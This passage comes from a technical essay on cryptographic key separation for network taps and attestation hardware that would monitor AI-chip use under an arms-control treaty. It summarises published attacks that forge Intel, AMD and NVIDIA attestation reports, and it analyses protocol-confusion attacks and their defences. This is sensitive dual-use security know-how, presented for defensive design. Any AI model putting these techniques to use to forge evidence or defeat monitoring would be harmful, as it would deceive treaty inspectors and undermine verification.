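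They took a key that vouches for Intel's attestation keys from a machine whose attestation status was fully up to date, and could then sign any false report. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI-chip workloads without protection, by presenting a report from a different computer. On AMD's processors, they recovered signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but not AMD's own attestation key. The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers from the same two universities had already taken an Intel signing key from servers with older memory, in an attack called WireTap.

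A host may be able to obtain a false attestation report without the key. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a board that makes some of the processor's writes to memory disappear, so the processor keeps using old data that the attacker prepared. On Intel's TDX, they used this to replace a virtual machine's recorded measurement with that of a trusted one. Genuine Intel firmware then produced a valid attestation report containing the false measurement. The parts cost $159. The attacker needs one brief visit to install the board, and the attack then runs entirely in software.

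Other attacks need no visit. Using only software, Shen and Qin recovered the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive all their versioned keys, so an attacker could forge reports for any firmware version. Both of their methods write permanently to the chip, which a laboratory could probably detect. *Fabricked* (2026) and XCA's *Mior* (2026) describe how someone who controls a server's software can forge AMD attestation reports by misdirecting memory traffic inside the processor.

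| Attack | What the attacker needs | Affected hardware | What the attacker gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TEE.fail | A board costing under $1,000 | Intel Xeon, 4th and 5th generation and Xeon 6 | Intel keys that can sign any report |
| DDRop | A $159 board and control of the server's software | Intel processors with TDX | False reports signed by genuine hardware |
| Shen and Qin's attack | Control of the server's software and firmware | AMD EPYC Milan | The secret behind all the chip's attestation keys |
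| Fabricked and Mior | Control of the server's software | AMD processors with SEV-SNP | False reports that pass verification |

The manufacturers do not promise protection against someone who can open the machine. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope, and Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) also puts them out of scope. AMD also saw no need to act on the second half of Shen and Qin's attack, because it depends on an earlier attack that uses an already disclosed flaw. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists updates against another physical attack for its EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 processors, although that attack was also out of scope.

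These policies make sense for a cloud company that guards its own servers, but under a treaty the host state runs the building and may be the attacker. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix and proposes that the organisation managing a machine certify the chip's unique number, so that users know a trustworthy organisation holds the machine. In a treaty system, that organisation would be the host. If the inspecting state issued the certificates instead, it would know which chip had signed a report, but the chip would still be in the host's building. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends running the attested machines at a third party that has no reason to cheat. That could suit a small evaluation computer, but states are very unlikely to move their main data centres to a neutral country.

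These attacks all targeted general-purpose processors, not network taps. Most worked through separate memory chips or complicated start-up software, whereas a tap could keep its key inside one simple chip. But the attacks cost university researchers very little, and a state could spend millions on a single device. A treaty designer should therefore assume that the host can extract the key from any device it can work on undisturbed.

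### When misuse is the better option

Reuse still matters for the inspector key, because the host cannot open a device in another country. It could try to steal the key through espionage or hacking, and Cankaya assumes that both states are among the world's best at that, but it would have to break into a building or network that the inspecting state guards. To misuse the key, the host only has to send messages that the inspecting state already accepts. This difference disappears if the states put the key at the host's site. Cankaya asks readers whether the inspecting state might need some representative of its systems close to the host's facility or inside it, and the obvious job for such a computer would be to sign challenges.

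One argument for misusing the device key rather than stealing it is that misuse leaves no physical trace, but theft may not leave one either. KU Leuven (2025) says that someone with access to the motherboard can carry out its Battering RAM attack, which uses a board on the memory bus much as TEE.fail does, without any trace. Such an attack still requires getting to the device, and in Cankaya's draft the states continuously monitor who enters a data centre and which devices they touch, and inspect the equipment at random. A malformed request gets past the guards because it looks like ordinary traffic.

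Misuse can leave another kind of evidence, because the inspecting state may hold a copy of the test value, the nonce or the note that the host sent. The host can't remove these records from the other state's archive the way it can remove a board. If the inspecting state's cryptographers find the flaw five years later, they can search the archive for every time the host exploited it.

Statements the host obtains through misuse verify as genuine, but so do statements signed with a stolen key, and a thief can make as many as they want without contacting the device again. A stronger reason to worry about misuse is that a flaw in the protocol affects every device built to the same design. The inspecting state would presumably register each tap's public key separately, so a stolen key would let the host impersonate only one tap. To steal the keys of 500 taps, a host would have to break into each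 one, but it could use the same confusing message on all of them. Replacing a tap makes its stolen key useless, but a new tap with the same message formats has the same flaw. Correcting the formats would stop misuse on every tap but would not prevent theft.

### The covert adversary

A state that cheats on a treaty usually wants to stay in it, so it has to weigh the risk of getting caught. Cankaya takes this model from Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, and states the condition for deterrence as

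chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain.

Suppose a secret training run is worth 10 units to the host and getting caught would lose it 100. The host is deterred if the chance of detection is above 10%. If tampering with one tap has a 5% risk of discovery, the host can tamper with two taps at a total risk of 9.75%, but a third would raise the risk to 14%. If misusing a tap's key through its normal interface has a 0.1% risk, the host can do it to about 105 taps before the total reaches 10%.

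These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each discovery is independent. That is reasonable for break-ins at separate sites but not for a flaw in the protocol, because one reviewer who found the flaw could expose every case at once. A host that relied on such a flaw would risk discovery for as long as the records exist.

The consequences of getting caught also depend on what the inspecting state can prove. As Cankaya points out, an inspector cannot tell from a failed check whether the cause was cheating, a bug or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, and a host that can blame a malfunction has less to fear. The agreement would also collapse if the inspecting state treated every bug as a violation. Nobody could explain away a circuit board between a processor and its memory. A DROWN attack on an old terminal would be easier to deny, since the host could blame faulty sensors. Misuse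 that puts the root of a false log into a request falls in between, because the 32 bytes cannot match by chance, but the host can claim that its software sent the wrong value.

The chance to rehearse also makes misusing a key more attractive than stealing one. Cankaya warns that a state can practise attacks in secret on a replica of the system. A copy of the protocol responds exactly as the real one does, so the host could know in advance whether a confusing message works. A replica of a tap is less useful for planning a break-in, because success also depends on the guards and cameras at the real site.

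### Trusted chips or network taps

How much key reuse matters depends on what the inspecting state has besides signatures. In some designs, trusted chips inside the host's servers report what they are running. Cankaya argues against relying on them, because rival states would not trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, or even their own. Nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have also hidden a malicious change in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon.

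Cankaya's draft does not require both sides to trust the taps. Ideally, several small devices from different supply chains hash the same traffic and compare results. The host's equipment forwards each message to remove any hidden signals in the light, but a fibre splitter sends a copy of what was forwarded back to the tap. The tap would therefore detect any message the host replaced. With a stolen key, the host could instead cut off the tap and produce all of the tap's messages itself, but it would have to do the same to every other device on that link.

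| | Trusted chips | Network taps with duplicate checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main evidence | Reports that the chip signs | Hashes from several devices, checked later against the data |
| If the host steals a device key | It can invent every report from that chip | It also has to silence and imitate the other devices |
| If the host misuses a device key | It gets false reports without touching the chip | It gains little while taps accept no requests, but a shared message format could expose all of them |
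| If the host misuses the inspector key | It can fake inspections or unlock functions | It can get a dishonest screening program approved |

If the host has unguarded access to trusted chips, separating their keys would achieve little, because the host could forge reports for less than the price of a laptop. Key separation matters more once the states guard the machines, because exploiting a flaw like SPDM's mode switch requires only a network connection.

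The tap design's separate devices protect against theft for the same reason as Simmons's chain of authentication, and both are vulnerable to a flaw common to all their parts. Taps that only hash and sign traffic give the host very little to misuse. Each function the states add, such as calibration or attestation on request, gives the host another way to influence what the key signs.

The inspector key is probably the more serious risk in this design, because its approvals determine which programs evaluate the evidence. Cankaya's separation of recording from evaluation limits the damage. If the states find that the host used a dishonest screening program, they can examine the old records again with a better one, as long as the host has kept the data. But a host with false receipts would claim that it had been free to delete the data.

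## What prevents these attacks, and what each defence misses

Many of the attacks so far would have failed if the two protocols had used different keys, so the usual advice is to give each purpose its own key. Someone still has to decide what counts as one purpose.

### The key separation rule

NIST, the US standards agency, has required since 2020 that, in general, "a single key shall be used for only one purpose". Its reasons are that two processes sharing a key may weaken each other, that a key with fewer uses does less damage if it leaks, and that some uses conflict, as in the earlier case of an archived decryption key that could also sign.

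The rule that a key should serve only one purpose has exceptions. One signature can prove both who sent a message and that nobody changed it, because a single process provides both services. A decryption key may also sign the first request for its own certificate. NIST's draft revision of *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) changes the rule's "shall" to "should", which turns a requirement into a strong recommendation. In spring 2026, NIST's *Key Management* web page still listed the revision as a draft.

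Both versions give "digital signatures" as an example of a single purpose. A network tap that signs attestation reports, log checkpoints and commitments with one key could therefore comply with the rule and still let a report pass for a checkpoint. The rule does forbid using one RSA key for both decryption and signing. A treaty would need a narrower definition that treats each kind of signed message as a separate purpose.

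Extra keys take up almost no space, even with post-quantum signatures. In the middle version of ML-DSA, a public key is 1,952 bytes, so three keys for each of 500 taps would take up about 2.9 megabytes. Each private key can be stored as a 32-byte seed.

Separate keys protect against misuse much better than against theft, because a host that can extract one key from a chip can probably extract the others. Separate keys also would not have stopped the mode switch in SPDM, where the long-term keys were already separate.

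### Deriving several keys from one root secret

A device can store one root secret and compute a key for each purpose from it:

checkpoint seed = HMAC(root, "tap 17, log checkpoints, 2027")

report seed = HMAC(root, "tap 17, attestation reports, 2027")

Each seed then produces a signing key pair. HMAC cannot feasibly be reversed, so someone who steals the checkpoint seed learns nothing useful about the root or the report seed. NIST's draft allows one symmetric master key to derive keys for different purposes and suggests replacing the master key after about a year.

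Someone who steals the root can compute every key the device derives from it, past or future, including expired keys that the device has erased. The device could replace the root with its own hash every year and erase the old value. A thief could then compute keys from that year onward, but not from earlier years.

The root key must also have only one purpose. Suppose the device uses it both to derive keys and to protect log entries with HMAC, and shows the host the code for each entry. The host could write the entry "tap 17, log checkpoints, 2027" and receive the checkpoint seed as the code. Separate signing keys would then give no protection, because the root key that produced them would itself be reused.

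Deriving ML-DSA seeds from a shared root would also depart from NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard*, which requires each seed to be a fresh random value from an approved generator. A tap could instead generate three independent seeds and store all 96 bytes, which is simpler and avoids a root whose theft would expose every key.

Key derivation gives two programs different keys only if its inputs differ between them. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two protected programs on the same machine derive the same key if the same developer signed both. The system relies on this because one program uses the shared key to check evidence from the other. In a treaty device, the same method could give the logging program and the attestation program the same key even though nobody decided they should share one.

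The inspecting state also needs to know that each new key belongs to the device. Sasaki and colleagues describe how this works in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The manufacturer certifies an endorsement key when it makes the chip. A checker can then use the endorsement key to confirm that a separate attestation key, which signs the reports, belongs to a genuine TPM. A tap could use the same arrangement to replace its working keys without a visit from inspectors, which would make it easier to follow NIST's suggested limit of about one to three years for a signing key. But a thief who extracted the tap's long-term identity key could certify their own working keys, so the identity key would be as sensitive as a root secret.

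### Labelling every input

Labels let one key serve several purposes more safely, provided that no labelled message can be read in two ways. Suppose a device puts the purpose directly before the content, and that two of its purposes are "log" and "log-repair". A log record that begins "-repair" then produces the same bytes as a repair record:

"log" + "-repair 0417" = "log-repair" + " 0417"

Writing the label's length first removes the ambiguity, because the log record then begins with 3 and the repair record with 10. The content may need lengths too, because without them site 1 with entry 23 and site 12 with entry 3 both become "123".

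ML-DSA has a field for such labels, called the context string, which can contain up to 255 bytes. The signer does not sign the message M alone but

00 | length of the context | context | M

where the first byte is 01 instead if the signer has hashed the message beforehand. A message to the public discussion of the draft standard, *Reminder*, had proposed both the marker for hashed messages and the context string. The checker has to supply the same context, or the signature fails. According to Connolly (2026), in *Security Considerations for ML-DSA*, a fixed context string for each protocol prevents cross-protocol attacks.

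The type byte in Certificate Transparency protects a key only if every message has one. The context string has an advantage here because its length byte is always signed. An application that leaves the context empty still signs 00 00 before its message, so its signatures cannot be mistaken for ones made with a non-empty context. But the empty string is the default, and two applications that both leave the context empty have no protection from each other. Ordinary tests would not reveal this problem.

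ML-DSA also allows a shortcut that can defeat the labels. Before using the private key, the signer reduces the public key, context and message to a 64-byte value called mu. Connolly notes that a separate module may compute mu, so that the module with the key receives only those 64 bytes. This helps with very large files, but in a treaty device it would make the calibration attack described earlier possible again. The host could compute mu for a false checkpoint, with the correct context string, and submit it as a test value. A tap doesn't need the shortcut, because its checkpoints are short enough for the chip to process whole.

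The label for the inspector key should include more than the purpose. An approval of evaluation code could carry a context such as "treaty A, site 17, approve code, until 2028". The host then could not use the approval at another site, under another treaty or after the flawed program had expired. The inspecting state would have to sign once per site, which would add about 130 kilobytes of signatures for 40 sites.

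### Labelled hashing

Hash functions need labels for the same reason. Security proofs often assume several unrelated random functions, while the software has only one real hash function. Programmers usually make several out of it by adding a number:

H₁(x) = H(1 | x), H₂(x) = H(2 | x)

Suppose a simplified scheme encrypts a random secret m, publishes H₁(m) so that the recipient can check the result, and uses H₂(m) as the session key. If the program uses plain SHA-256 for both, without the numbers that distinguish them, the two values are identical and the program publishes the session key.

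In *Separate Your Domains*, Bellare, Davis and Günther studied how candidates for the American post-quantum encryption standard handled this. Of the 26 they classified, 12 used something like the numbers above. Another ten used their own methods, which could be proved secure but might fail after slight changes, and one used a method of doubtful validity. The remaining three (BIG QUAKE, DAGS and Round2) were broken. For two of these, an attacker could compute the session key from the ciphertext and public key in about the time a legitimate recipient needs to decrypt. For the third, the attacker got 192 bits of the key. A long public review had apparently missed all three attacks.

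They also proved that labelling works in general if no label is the beginning of another. "Log" and "log-repair" break this condition, and adding each label's length restores it. Giving each use inputs of a different length, without labels, can also be secure, but they call this method "brittle and prone to misuse". A treaty device that relied on reports being longer than log records would have the same weakness, because a later change to either format could make the lengths equal.

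Labels cannot protect a key that is used for decryption. In DROWN, the server revealed whether a message's padding was valid before any label inside the message could have an effect. An attacker who uses this kind of padding oracle to forge signatures can also put the correct label in the signed block.

### Purpose limits in certificates

A certificate can state what its key is for. In the common X.509 format, one field can limit a key to uses such as signing or encryption, and another can list applications such as identifying a web server or signing software. NIST requires protection for information about a key's purpose. The certificate's signature provides this protection, because changing the stated purpose invalidates the signature.

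But only the person or program checking a signature reads these fields. The chip that holds the private key normally never sees the certificate and will sign whatever its interface accepts. Suppose the two states give the tap's calibration procedure its own key, with a certificate limited to calibration. The host can still get that key to sign the hash of a false checkpoint. The inspecting state's software should then do four things:

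1. Check the treaty body's signature on the certificate.
2. Check that the certificate has not expired.
3. Check that the certificate permits the key to sign log checkpoints.
4. Check the signature on the checkpoint.

If the software skips the third step, it accepts the false checkpoint, and the omission could go unnoticed for years, as the missing check in `tpm2 checkquote` did.

A register of keys would be safer than a certificate sent with each message. The software would look up the key for "tap 17, log checkpoints" and check the signature against only that key. A signature from the calibration key would then fail automatically, as a mislabelled signature does in Certificate Transparency.

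Certificate categories may also be too broad. The ALPACA attack redirected web requests to mail and file servers, and certificates normally put web, mail and file servers in one category, TLS servers. A treaty certificate marked only for "signing" would not separate reports from checkpoints either.

### Proofs that protocols are secure together

Changing any mode of SPDM could mean repeating part of the months of work that went into the combined model. Composition theorems can reduce this work by showing that if protocols are each secure alone and meet certain conditions, they are also secure together. For some theorems, a program can check these conditions without exploring every possible run.

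*Protocol composition for arbitrary primitives* (Ciobâcă and Cortier, 2010) shows that protocols may share keys and other data if they use different cryptographic operations. This doesn't help a tap whose jobs all use signatures. *Composing security protocols* (2014) lets protocols share standard operations such as encryption if each protocol labels its uses differently. Its theorem covers only the labelled versions, so a designer who proves the originals secure but deploys them without labels gets no guarantee.

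Groß and Mödersheim, in *Vertical Protocol Composition*, consider protocols that run inside one another, as when an inspector opens an encrypted session through a virtual private network. They built a small protocol that is secure alone but fails when it runs inside itself. Alice and Bob share two secret keys, one for each direction. To open a channel, the initiator encrypts the shared key for its own direction to the other party's public key and sends it. The other party replies with a random session number, encrypted first to the initiator's public key and then with the shared key for the reply's direction. Each later message begins with the session number, unencrypted. The attack uses a second handshake sent through the first channel:

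1. Alice opens a channel to Bob, then starts the same protocol again inside it. Her new opening message contains the key she uses for sending to Bob, encrypted to Bob's public key and then with that same key by the outer channel.
2. The attacker intercepts this message.
3. Bob starts a handshake with Alice, and the attacker answers with the intercepted message.
4. The message has the form Bob expects, with Alice's key in the place of the session number. Bob accepts it and puts the "session number" in front of his next message, unencrypted.

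The attacker now has the key. Groß and Mödersheim point out that one label inside the encrypted reply would stop the attack. Their theorem also requires that both parties contribute fresh randomness to each channel key and that no channel key is sent as part of a message. They say TLS and IKE meet these conditions but Kerberos, a widely used login protocol, does not, because its server generates the session keys alone. They do not claim the conditions are necessary, so a protocol that fails them may still be secure. *A framework for compositional verification of security protocols* similarly requires long-term secret keys to be used only as keys, never as message content.

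Shared memory is a harder problem, and SPDM's flaw involved it. Hess, Mödersheim and Brucker, in *Stateful Protocol Composition in Isabelle/HOL*, prove a theorem for protocols that read and change the same database. In their example, two protocols add users' public keys to one list of valid keys. One relies on a visit in person and on signatures, and the other on passwords. Both must follow the same contract, under which each adds a key only if the user really created it and the server has not accepted it before. The researchers then prove each protocol secure alongside a simplified version of the other, containing only the steps that affect shared data. The two protocols' messages must also be distinct, except those the designers declare as shared.

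The proof is more than 27,000 lines long and took about 36 person-months, but a computer has checked all of it, and others can now apply the theorem with much less work. A contract of this kind might have exposed the SPDM flaw. It could have required that only a session with an authorised partner may fill the memory slot for the finished key, and certificate mode would have broken that rule whenever the requester did not have to sign. The two states' register of device keys is also a shared database, since the procedures for installing, replacing and revoking keys would all change it.

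*Oracle simulation* presents a framework for proving that protocols are secure in combination, even when they share long-term secrets and pass state to one another. Each protocol must then be analysed separately against a stronger attacker.

*Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) calculates the smallest sets of assumptions a protocol needs to meet a goal. In one example, a device proves it is present by signing a random challenge along with both parties' names, and the checker must assume only that the device's key is secret and the challenge is fresh. Mittal and Thakkar also combined protocols in pairs. Two of the combinations needed exactly the assumptions their parts needed, but a third needed more because messages from one protocol could be mistaken for messages of the other. They conjecture that the extra assumptions disappear if neither protocol can create or open the other's encrypted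 messages. Negotiators could use such a calculation to see whether a new procedure adds to what the inspecting state must trust.

A proof about one function of a device does not cover the others. *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve* (Zain, Mähn and colleagues, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof that nobody can forge an attestation report without breaking the signature scheme. The proof covers only attestation, not the case where a log record can be read as a report.

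A proof can also miss problems with key distribution, because it may assume that everyone already has the right public keys. Cheval, Cortier and Warinschi combine protocols with the certificate systems that deliver those keys and identify several reasons the combination can fail.

Most of these theorems treat the cryptography as perfect, as Tamarin does, and they apply only to the protocols as written. If a device accepts a command missing from the model, the theorem doesn't apply to that device.

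### A register of permitted messages

A treaty could therefore include a public list of every message that each key may sign. No published treaty design contains such a register. For the running example, it might look like this:

| Key | Label | Content | Who can request it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tap signing key | Checkpoint | Root, number of entries | Nobody, because the tap signs on a schedule |
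| Tap signing key | Report | Nonce, measurement | The inspecting state |
| Tap calibration key | Self-test | A counter kept by the chip | Any technician |
| Inspector challenge key | Challenge | Site, hash of the record, date | The inspecting state's software |
| Inspector approval key | Approved code | Treaty, site, hash of the program, expiry date | Named officials of the inspecting state |

The self-test now signs a counter, so a technician can still confirm that the chip works but can't choose what the chip signs. The chip would build each message from its fields, add the label itself and refuse every other request. These rules are stricter than those for a TPM's restricted key.

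Both states would review each new message type before any device accepted it. If the chip adds the labels, the reviewers mainly need to confirm that the new label is unambiguous and that the content has a fixed meaning. Without labels, they would have to compare an eleventh message type with each of the existing ten. The reviewers would also have to check what the new message changes in the device's memory, and rerun the proofs if it affects anything that another protocol uses.

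Requiring consent for every change would let the host block repairs, such as removing an old message type with a known flaw. If each entry had an expiry date, a state would instead need the other's agreement to keep an old type. The inspecting state would need a replacement in force before that date, or the host could end the monitoring by refusing to renew the entry.

The register describes what a key should sign, but a device may do more with it. Felsch and colleagues found VPN equipment with an undocumented mode that was open to attack, and SPDM lets manufacturers add their own commands. The states would have to compare the register with the code that can reach the key. They would also have to list which messages each key may decrypt, what errors the device returns, and the order in which it accepts messages. DROWN and the SPDM attack exploited these details, which a list of signed messages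 would not have covered.

### One key or several

The best argument for a single key is that people make mistakes when they handle keys. NIST acknowledges that where staff distribute keys by hand, fewer and better-controlled distributions may be safer than frequent, poorly controlled ones. Under a treaty, both states might have to watch each key being created, record the key and confirm it at every inspection. Three keys in each of 500 taps would mean registering 1,500 public keys, and a clerk who swapped two of them could make genuine records look forged.

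Much of this extra work is avoidable. A tap can generate three keys during the same visit, and one certificate can list all three with their purposes. The states would still need software that picks the right key for each message, but a single key would require equally careful software to check the labels.

Separate keys also limit the effect of a mistake. If a new message format turns out to be ambiguous, the states can revoke its key and keep the others. With a single key, they would have to replace it everywhere and decide which old records to trust.

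A reasonable compromise for the taps is to use one signing key for reports, checkpoints and commitments, if the chip itself builds and labels every message. Calibration, maintenance and anything else that accepts free text from the host should use another key. Decryption should have its own key, even where a proof of joint security would allow it to share one.

The inspector's two signing jobs need firmer separation, with a different key for each. Software has to sign challenges all day, so the key for that job must be online. The states would approve evaluation code perhaps a few times a year, so officials could read what they sign and use a key kept offline. If one key did both jobs, software that responds to the host's data could produce the most powerful signature in the system, the one that approves evaluation code.

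### Which defence stops which attack

The table assumes the attacker cannot extract the keys. A proof or a review only finds flaws, which somebody still has to fix.

| Attack | Separate long-term keys | Labels | Proof of the whole system | Register and joint review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A log record passes for an attestation report | Stop it if verifiers accept only the right key | Stop it if verifiers check them | Finds it if the model includes both formats | Can find it |
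| A device signs a ready-made hash, as in the calibration attack | Stop it if verifiers accept only the right key | Stop it only if the chip does the hashing | Finds it if the model includes the command | Can find it if the command is listed |
| An old device decrypts messages meant for a new one, as in DROWN | Stop it if each generation has its own key | Do not stop it | Usually misses it, because the model assumes perfect cryptography | Misses it unless the register covers decryption and errors |
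| A decryption oracle produces signatures | Stop it | Do not stop it | Usually misses it, for the same reason | Can find it if the register covers decryption |
| A session starts in one mode and finishes in another, as in SPDM | Do not stop it | Do not stop it | Finds it if one model contains all the modes | Misses it unless the register covers the order of messages |
| A commitment reuses a signature's random number | Stop it if the two numbers come from different keys | Stop it if the derivation of each number includes its purpose | Finds it only if the model includes how the device derives the numbers | Can find it if reviewers examine the derivation |
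| A host uses an old approval again, or at another site | Stop it if keys differ by site and period | Stop it if they include the site and expiry date | Finds it if the model includes several sites and periods | Can find it |
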